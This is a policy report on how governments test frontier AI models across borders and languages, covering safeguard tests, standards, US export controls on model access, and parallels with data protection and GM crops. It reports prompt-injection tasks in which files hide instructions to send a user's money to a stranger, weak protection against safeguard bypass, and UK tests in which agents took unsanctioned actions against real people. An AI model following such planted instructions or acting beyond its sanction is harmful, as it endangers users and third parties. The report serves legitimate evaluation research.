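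*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Singapore's institute ran about 700 prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Participants translated them into nine languages besides English, although some languages had only part of the set. A third model graded the answers, and people at the participating institutes checked the grades. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

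On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Protection was weakest against attempts to bypass safeguards.

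The grading was less reliable than these averages suggest. Automated and human grades differed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. In most of these cases, the model gave a warning and then harmful information, and the automated grader marked the answer as acceptable. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, and in Japanese they could be larger than the difference between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

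People disagreed as well, sometimes because their countries' laws differ. One prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders objected that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested a violation there. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Better statistics can't resolve this disagreement, because the correct answer differs between the two countries. Vij and colleagues call for tests that reflect each country's context, which would make them more valid locally but harder to compare. Tests involving cyberattacks and biological weapons should cause fewer such disputes, since governments differ less about whether these are harmful.

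A second exercise examined AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests, which used 158 tasks in nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others as graders. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent requests involving a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed the first kind by refusing, but failed the second if it refused the innocent request. An institute that counted every refusal as safe would therefore have given an overcautious agent a much better score.

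The participants were more interested in problems of method than in the scores. They found it fairly easy to translate a task but not its tools, because they had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. They also used simulated tools so that no agent could do real damage, which made the tests somewhat less realistic.

In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published a more direct test of comparability, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026). The institutes agreed on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks and on how to score them, then each built its own testing environment. In the Korean environment, the agent had to decide to question a simulated user, while the Singaporean environment automatically alternated turns between the agent and the user. None of the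 three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

The institutes also had to decide how to score an agent that never reached the risky part of a task. Suppose a test includes ten chances to leak information. One agent breaks down early, meets only two of them and handles both safely, while another meets all ten and handles nine safely. If the evaluators ignore the chances that never arose, the first agent scores 100 per cent and the second 90, although there is much less evidence that the first is safe. Baek and colleagues therefore also counted how often a risk never arose.

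This evidence is indirect for the three jurisdictions because none of them ran the June tests. The clearest recent link between Britain and the United States is a joint paper by AISI and CAISI, cited in NAAIMES's guidance, on how to analyse test records. However, the network's published exercises do not show whether the two institutes would get the same result from the same model.

### How a method could become a rule

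Methods probably spread fastest through shared software, because evaluators who adopt a program also tend to adopt its default settings. NAAIMES recommends programs such as Inspect and Moonshot, and Singapore used Moonshot for its part in both of the network's exercises. Using the software is voluntary, however, and a regulator would need something more formal to enforce.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, has written a draft on automated testing, NIST AI 800-2. The network's guidance builds on it more than on any other document, so American methods have had considerable influence even though the United States did not take part in the 2025 exercises. In May 2026 NIST also said that a group in its AI consortium would prepare "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards, and submit them to the private bodies that write formal standards.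 The consortium has about 280 member organisations, but FedScoop found no public record of its earlier meetings or results, so it is hard to predict how much the group will produce.

Formal standards for testing frontier models are less developed than standards for managing or securing AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, not how to score a model. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI published 13 security principles for AI in January 2026. These address threats such as tampering with training data, but two institutes could follow them and still test a model's abilities differently. Singapore is seeking a common testing standard, according to the Computer Weekly headline *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*.

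In the EU, a testing method already has a possible route into enforcement. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the result). NAAIMES cites these requirements, and its advice on records and realistic conditions would help a developer meet them. The AI Office also contributes to the network's work. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the Office's safety unit as a co-author of a series on good practice. The Office has legal powers over developers that AISI and CAISI lack, so its staff could apply methods they helped develop.

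However, following the guidance does not prove that a provider complies with the Code. The AI Act lets providers rely on the Code only until the EU has a harmonised standard, an official technical standard whose followers are presumed to comply with the Act. If European standards bodies chose different methods, the network's guidance could lose its influence in the EU.

Several links of this kind exist on paper, but what each of them commits anyone to is limited.

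| Link | In writing | Only hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Network guidance and NIST's draft | The guidance builds on the draft | That developers and regulators will use both |
| Network guidance and the EU Code | The guidance cites the Code's requirements | That the AI Office will accept tests done this way |
| US state acts and testing standards | Large developers must explain how their frameworks use national and international standards | That they will choose the same testing standard |
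| NIST's zero drafts and formal standards | NIST plans to submit the drafts | That standards bodies will adopt them and other countries will follow |
| Britain and Canada | An agreement to work on "interoperable standards" | That each will recognise practices approved by the other |

The British and Canadian agreement of October 2026, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, also commits the two governments to "exploring" coordinated evaluations. Britain made a similar agreement with Australia in May, which covers shared research and developing good testing practice, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain is thus building bilateral partnerships alongside the network, but neither of these is with the EU or the United States.

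### The standards promised for Miami

AISI is due to publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement does not say whether the standards will cover test methods, safeguards or incident reporting, or how they relate to the network's guidance. They would go well beyond testing if they covered all four aims that Prime Minister Andy Burnham named for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

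The standards are "for discussion", so publishing them will not by itself bind anyone. AISI can supply expertise, but other governments would have to adopt the standards. Britain will have more time to persuade them when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and seeks a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact.

The leaders are also due to consider the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American proposal, at Miami. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that all G20 members endorsed the principles in September. The principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and not to create new AI regulators. A common test method would be compatible with that advice because existing agencies or the companies themselves could use it, but a common duty to stop a release after a bad result would be much harder to reconcile with the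 principles.

### Who decides what a score means

Better measurement can resolve disputes between governments about what a model can do, but they may still weigh its benefits and dangers differently and disagree about how much risk to accept. NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance. If the institutes in London, Brussels and Washington all found that a model solved 56 per cent of the hacking tasks, one government might want to delay the release. Another might prefer to give the model to defenders first, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. A third might accept the risk because a foreign competitor had a similar model.

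Governments set the goal of shared risk thresholds at Seoul in 2024, but the network's guidance, two years later, contains none. In September 2026 more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration calling for compulsory testing before release. It gave no test methods, thresholds or penalties, according to the Russian-language report *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (2026). The signatories suggested that the UN consider creating a body to develop standards and to convene governments when a model reached a level of capability agreed in advance.

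The United States is reluctant to give an international body such a role. At a conference in Singapore in October, a UN envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for minimum testing standards and certified auditors, like those in accounting. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the same conference that cybersecurity could not be "turned over to the international institutions", as The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports. The disagreement is more about authority than science, since American officials have helped write the methods that such auditors might use.

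Even if governments shared a threshold, one government's finding would not bind another. If AISI found that a model had crossed the threshold, the EU's AI Office and California's attorney general could treat the finding as evidence, but each would still have to decide under its own law. Governments have agreed to accept one another's test data for products such as chemicals, but not for frontier models.

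## How access to models crosses borders, and who can refuse it

A testing institute can only evaluate a model if someone gives it access. Most of the leading developers are American, so British and European testers depend on foreign companies and, since the summer of 2026, on what the US government lets those companies share.

### Three kinds of access

"Access" can mean that a government's experts test a model, often before release and with safeguards switched off. It can mean that customers abroad use the finished product. It can also mean that a regulator has the legal power to demand information from a developer or take its model off the market.

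| Kind of access | Who can refuse it | What it gives a government to bargain with |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by a government institute | The developer, if testing is voluntary, and in practice its home government | Early knowledge of what a model can do, and expertise that developers value |
| Use by foreign customers | The developer and its home government | The home government can threaten to cut allies off; the customers' government can offer only their business |
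| A regulator's legal power | The developer, but only by breaking the law or leaving the market | The threat of a fine or a closed market |

Britain relies on testing. AISI's specialists can find flaws that a developer has missed, and a developer gains credibility when a respected government body examines its model. Companies can stop cooperating if those benefits no longer seem to justify the effort. The EU relies mainly on legal power. The United States tests models by agreement and, because the developers are based there, can also stop them from serving customers abroad.

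The strength of a regulator's threat depends on what the developer would lose by ignoring it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $500 million a year in profit in a foreign market, and giving the regulator there documents and test access would cost $20 million. Cooperating is cheaper if the developer thinks refusing carries more than a 4 per cent chance (20 ÷ 500) of losing that market for a year. Now suppose its own government has told it not to share the model, and defying that order would cost it $2 billion in contracts and export permissions. Even if the developer were certain to lose the foreign market for a year, that would cost only a quarter as much. A regulator can therefore overcome a company's reluctance much more easily than the objections of the company's government.

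A country that closes its market to a model also harms itself, because its banks, hospitals and security services lose access to the model. A developer that knows this may doubt that the regulator would go through with it.

### How testing before release works

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements continue on updated terms. Government evaluators can test a model before and after its release, including in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

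The tests focus on abilities that matter for national security, and developers often supply a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards. AISI works in much the same way. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that, for a hacking exercise in July 2026, AISI gave models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block requests for help with an attack. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. A developer that supplies a model without full safeguards therefore runs some risk that the test will go wrong and that the public will learn of it.

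A bad result has no automatic consequence in either country, and neither institute can block a release. CAISI can inform other parts of the US government, which may then put pressure on the developer, and AISI can warn the developer and British ministers. In October, Britain's AI minister could only appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to the Cabinet Office. The most direct legal consequence would probably come from California, whose attorney general could act if a large developer released a model in breach of its own published framework.

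### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 meant to make American testing more regular. Under it, developers would share powerful new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the process was to be voluntary and the order ruled out turning it into a licensing regime.

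The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that measure whether a model can carry out attacks. That description does not include biological weapons, which CAISI's agreements and the state laws also address. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. Outsiders therefore could not tell what counted as a bad score, and foreign institutes could not copy the tests.

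The day after the announcement, officials met the companies and said the review would cover only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people familiar with the discussions, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) notes that Meta and Nvidia develop open models. The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a dangerous open model can be kept from spreading only before its release.

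Foreign testers, though, can download the weights of open models without asking anyone for permission. The international network used two such models in its exercise on safeguards in different languages. Disputes over access are almost entirely about closed models.

### The export ban on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order on voluntary testing, the administration issued an export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. Officials acted after discovering a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article based on Financial Times reporting. The ban also covered foreign employees of American AI companies.

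The directive's likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive technology. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, releasing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which would explain how an export ban could apply to an engineer in San Francisco. The law fits ordinary chatbot use less well, because Congress wrote it with transfers of goods, software and technical knowledge in mind. A customer who sends questions to a company's servers receives answers without receiving the model.

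Anthropic responded by taking its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. A plausible reason is that a company selling over the internet cannot easily establish the citizenship of every user, including every employee of a business customer. If so, the restriction on who may use a model in practice determined whether anyone abroad could use it.

Allied governments objected. The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners. In August, the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. British officials feared for both national security and the economy, since companies without the best models could fall behind competitors that had them. The technology industry complained that the US government's approach to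 advanced models was unsystematic.

The ban was temporary, but it is less clear why it ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the "temporary export restrictions" without giving the conditions for lifting them. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 28 July, so by then either the ban was over or British testers had an exemption. The reason for lifting the ban matters to an ally because it affects whether foreign customers can predict how the next one would end. They could expect a similar ending if the government lifted this ban because Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, but not if the decision was political.

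### Requests that are hard to refuse

Less than two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

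OpenAI's executives pointed out at the time that the request came before the voluntary framework existed. Reports then spread that the government was also choosing who could use models already in limited release. Anthropic's programme for Mythos is called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar one called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary. In Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, a US official says that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies."

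The official may be right about the law. But when OpenAI received its request, a government order had just cut Anthropic off from its foreign customers, and OpenAI had good reason to think the same could happen with GPT-5.6. A company in that position may agree to almost any request, and an allied government cannot tell from outside whether the company or the US government made the decision.

### Why Britain did not test Mythos 5.1

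Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release but did not receive this one, although comparable American organisations did. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that the company offered the model only to a few vetted organisations, all in the United States. A more widely available product, Claude Fable 5.1, uses the same underlying model with stricter protections on cybersecurity and biology. Testing Fable 5.1 instead would not have been enough for AISI, because the protections would have hidden the abilities it most wanted to measure.

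Anthropic gave no public reason. It declined to comment to the Financial Times and did not answer ITPro before publication. At the launch, it said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A request from Washington.** Some British officials suspected this, according to Minval Politika, but nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic's statement about coordination is consistent with it, and so is the American request that Politico reported later that month.
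- **Caution after the June ban.** Anthropic may have kept the model in the United States without being asked, to avoid another export order.
- **The July tests.** Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded. The company might have wanted to avoid a repeat, although no report shows that this influenced the decision.

A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a pattern in which AISI would no longer see the most advanced models. Publicly, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week.

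The Astra test makes it unlikely that the United States had a general ban on British testing in early September. Later that month, Britain's position became clearer and worse. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

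The official's account is consistent with the Astra test if the Americans had finished their own review of Astra first. On that reading, Washington allows allies to test American models but insists on testing them first. The order matters because developers like to release a model soon after testing it. If the American review takes up most of the time before launch, AISI can't test the model until after its public release.

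Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models, following work with the developers and the US government. The announcement did not name the models, so it does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. If they included the models released on 22 September, those had already been on sale for 20 days. Testing after release can still help governments and companies prepare their defences, but it is too late for a developer to fix a flaw before anyone could exploit it.

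### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission does not have to rely on a developer's goodwill. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can take a case through several steps:

1. It can request documents and other information, such as the results of a developer's own tests.
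2. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
4. It can fine the developer.

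The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model for evaluation, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission seems to have started with persuasion. Mondaq's mid-September survey of responses to the summer's events, published six weeks after the powers took effect, mentioned an EU invitation to the leading developers but no enforcement action. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also promised to work with partners such as Canada and the UK on evaluating models. The EU has an interest in AISI's experience because a right to examine models is of little use without people who know how to test them.

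Two limits on these powers affect access across borders. First, the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, although signatories of the Code send a report on the model beforehand. Second, the powers cover only models on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would have had difficulty demanding to test it. If Fable 5.1 was on sale in Europe, the Commission might have obtained some of the same information through that product, because the two products share an underlying model and the Act regulates that model.

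### The British clause on AI developers

Britain may be moving towards similar powers. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting networks in essential services.

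Accounts of the new clause differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the government, Smith (2026) reads it as allowing officials to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse.

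Smith's account shows how a cybersecurity law could apply to a developer in California. If a British energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers and come under the bill. The same could apply to a developer whose open-weight model another company had built on. The clause would apply "anywhere in the world" in the sense that the developer's location would not matter, but the developer would still need a connection to an essential service in Britain.

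The two accounts may both be right. Ministers often take a broad power in an act and set its limits later, and Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The clause's practical reach will depend largely on those regulations, which strengthens Smith's complaint about scrutiny. The House of Commons held its main debate on the bill on 16 June, four months before the clause existed, and she expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. The clause was still a proposal when she wrote on 24 October.

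Members of the House of Lords, Parliament's second chamber, proposed stronger or different measures. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government rejected. Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres.

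An emergency shutdown power would not stop another government from switching the models off. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, makes this point in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, arguing that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in the argument because Civo competes with American cloud providers. So does Proton, a Swiss technology company whose survey found that 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services. But the June directive showed that another government could cut off access to the models.

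### American methods or laws of their own

Because they depend on American developers, allies might adopt American testing methods and accept American priorities to keep their access to models, or they might pass laws that give them a right to that access.

The case for the first rests mostly on how AISI regained access in October. If British testers need Washington's agreement, they have a reason to run tests that CAISI finds useful and to report the results in a form it can use. The international network's guidance already draws heavily on a draft by CAISI's parent agency. Such pressure on British methods is plausible, but AISI and CAISI were working together long before the June ban, and nobody has shown that AISI changed a test in return for access to a model.

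The British clause is the best evidence for the second, but the timing fits only loosely. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that, four days after the directive, the Commons voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on digital sovereignty, which would have covered reliance on foreign technology. The government acted only after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Telecompaper also describes the clause in terms of incidents, and Mondaq lists the July attack on Hugging Face among the reasons for Lord Tarassenko's amendments. Worries about access probably added to the pressure for legislation, but the incidents better explain its content.

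The EU is also trying to rely less on American suppliers. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign providers, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. That could eventually strengthen Europe's position against both American companies and the American government, but data centres take years to build and would not by themselves give Europe a frontier model.

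Opponents of legislation argue that it will make access worse. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so data protection rules or the companies' own plans must account for at least some of the delays. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it would have affected about 4 per cent of releases.

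The two directions are also compatible. Britain could use tests developed with the Americans and back them with legal powers like the Commission's. Test methods would then converge across all three jurisdictions, and enforcement only between Britain and the EU.

Legal powers would help more with some models than with others. The table below shows how each government's position applies to three kinds of model, assuming Smith's account of the British clause is correct.

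| Model | AISI under voluntary testing | European Commission | Britain with the new clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, on sale in Europe and Britain | Only if the developer agrees | Can demand access once the model is on the market | Can demand access if an essential service relies on the model |
| Closed, offered only in the United States | Only if the developer agrees, and probably Washington too | Probably no power, unless a product in Europe uses the same model | Probably no power |
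| Open weights | Can download it | Can download it, and can demand documents if the developer offers it in Europe | Can download it, and may have powers over the developer |

The laws are most useful for models that allied governments can already buy and least useful for a model like Mythos 5.1, which a developer keeps in its home country because it is unusually capable. To test such a model before its release, the UK and the EU would still have to ask the company for access, and the events of September suggest that the company would ask the US government first.

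## What data protection, genetically modified crops, chemicals and aircraft show

American and European regulators have dealt for decades with products from each other's markets in other industries. Data protection is the best-known case of companies and governments abroad following EU rules. The US and the EU shared much of the science on genetically modified (GM) crops but adopted opposite policies. Governments agreed to accept one another's test data on chemicals. They also agreed to rely on one another's aircraft approvals, but two crashes in 2018 and 2019 made European regulators reconsider.

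### Data protection: similar laws, broken agreements

In 1995 the EU adopted a common law on personal data, which also limited when companies could send the data to countries without adequate protection. This gave foreign governments that wanted data to flow freely a reason to pass similar laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Commission proposed in 2012, replaced the 1995 law in May 2018 and kept this rule. It allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

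The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with data privacy laws at the start of 2017 and 172 by early 2025. Most of the 172 had a law before the GDPR took effect, so these totals exaggerate its influence. Some later laws do follow it closely, and *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) gives Brazil's as an example. The US Congress has never passed a general privacy law, and California and other states chose a different model from the EU's. The EU requires websites to get users' consent before tracking them (opt-in), while California lets websites track users until they object (opt-out).

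Because the United States had no comparable law, it and the EU needed a special arrangement for transferring data. Under the first, Safe Harbor (2000), American companies promised to follow privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Its successor, the Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until July 2020, when the court ruled that American law did not give Europeans' data "essentially equivalent" protection. A third arrangement began in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, but the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

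The first two arrangements failed because they mainly changed company practices, while the court objected to the American government's powers. No company could promise to protect its customers from its own country's intelligence agencies. Data continued to cross the Atlantic after each ruling, mostly under standard contracts that the Commission had approved.

### Tracking on the same websites in ten countries

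Similar laws need not lead to similar behaviour. Yu and colleagues compared how websites treat visitors from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and the United States. In January 2025 they visited 525 of the world's most popular websites from a server in each of these ten countries, using one in California for the United States. Their software loaded each site, watched it for 60 seconds without clicking on anything, and counted its connections to outside companies that track users for advertising, analytics or social media. They based their main comparison on the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries.

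The software's inactivity is important to the design. A site should not start tracking a German visitor who ignores a cookie banner (the notice asking for permission to track), because they have not consented, but it may track a Californian who does the same, because they have not objected.

| Visited from | Average tracker connections per site | Sites showing a cookie banner |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.2 | 73.8% |
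| Spain | 5.3 | 72.9% |
| The eight other countries | 9.7 | 36.7% to 46.2%, depending on the country |

Germany and Spain together averaged 4.8 connections, 50.5 per cent below the average elsewhere. California had the most, with 11.7. The websites were the same in every country, so the difference must come from how the sites treated visitors from different places.

The results for banners were more mixed. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28 per cent) showed a banner in all ten countries and 97 showed none anywhere. Another 72 showed one in exactly two countries, which were Germany and Spain for 68 of those sites. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law has had a moderate Brussels effect but has acted mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does little for anyone else.

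Costs plausibly explain the difference between banners and trackers. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, and compliance software does this automatically, so treating Europeans differently is cheap. Tracking brings in advertising revenue, so a site that reduced it worldwide would lose money in every market where the law allows tracking. Showing everyone a banner costs much less, and some operators apparently find it simpler than keeping two versions.

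However, many websites show the banner outside Europe without restricting tracking as much as they do in Europe. Yu and colleagues compared ignoring the banner with accepting it on a sample of 36 sites. Ignoring it reduced tracker connections by 48.5 per cent in Germany but only 21.1 per cent in California.

Even the 28 per cent may overstate EU influence, because all ten countries generally require websites to give some notice of tracking. A site that shows a banner everywhere could be following ten local laws. On the other hand, five of the eight countries outside the EU also require opt-in consent, and hardly any site showed banners only in those countries. Yu and colleagues caution that the correlation they found does not prove that the law caused it. They also tested only two EU countries.

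They think enforcement is the most likely reason that similar laws have such different effects. By March 2026, European regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. South Korea's law also requires opt-in consent, but its regulators have concentrated on a few prominent cases. Of the most popular Korean sites, 75.9 per cent connected to a tracker, while only 1.8 per cent showed a banner. Differences in advertising markets could explain part of this, but such a large gap suggests many site operators don't expect to be punished. If the pattern holds for AI, a country that copies the EU's AI Act without funding an equivalent of the AI Office is unlikely to change developers' behaviour much.

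America has also influenced Europe. California and four other states recognise Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share their data. The EU is considering similar signals in a package of amendments to its digital laws. Texas requires companies to honour such a signal only if they already do so to comply with a similar law in another state, so Texas benefits from California's rule at almost no extra cost to companies.

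### Why GM crops stayed divided

The United States decided in 1986 to regulate GM crops under existing laws, through the agencies that already dealt with food, plants and pesticides. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration has treated most GM foods like other foods, and developers can consult it voluntarily before selling them. The EU passed a special law in 1990 that covered crops because of the technique used to create them, regardless of the plant's traits. Every GM crop needs authorisation there. Since 2004, food has also needed a label if more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient is GM.

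Governments did harmonise their scientific method for assessing the safety of genetically modified (GM) food. In 1993 experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommended comparing a GM food with its conventional counterpart and investigating any differences. The UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, adopted guidelines based on this approach in 2003. Scientists on both sides of the Atlantic have reached similar conclusions. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded research projects and found that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones.

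By then, the two policies were far apart. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 several member states declared they would block new approvals. American farmers lost most of their maize exports to the EU, which US officials valued at about $300 million a year. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel ruled for them in 2006, on fairly narrow grounds. It found that the EU had caused undue delay, and that bans by six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it left the EU free to require authorisation.

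The EU then approved dozens of GM crops for import, mainly as animal feed, but almost none for cultivation. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban growing an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or agricultural policy. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out that year. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, more than 90 per cent of the land planted with maize and soya is planted with GM varieties.

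Trade did not close the regulatory gap, partly because European livestock farmers could still import the foreign soya they depended on, most of which was GM. Food companies that wanted to avoid a GM label could order conventional crops separately. Once traders had learned to keep the two supplies apart, neither side had to adopt the other's rules. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops for the European market, which reinforced the gap by leaving fewer European companies to lobby for a change.

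Shared science did not close the gap over GM crops either, because much of the dispute was about other questions. Early GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so European shoppers had little reason to accept even a very small risk. The first shipments arrived in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans, and official assurances about food had lost much of their credibility. Regulators also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some asked whether a product was dangerous, and a study that found no evidence of harm could satisfy them. Others asked whether anybody needed to take the risk, which such a study could not answer.

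The two sides have made a few practical concessions. In 2009 European ports turned away American soya because it contained traces of GM maize that the EU had not yet approved, and in 2011 the EU began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1 per cent in feed. Monsanto had shelved its GM wheat in 2004, when American growers feared losing foreign buyers. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to treat some gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. Even so, the basic difference over GM crops has lasted more than three decades.

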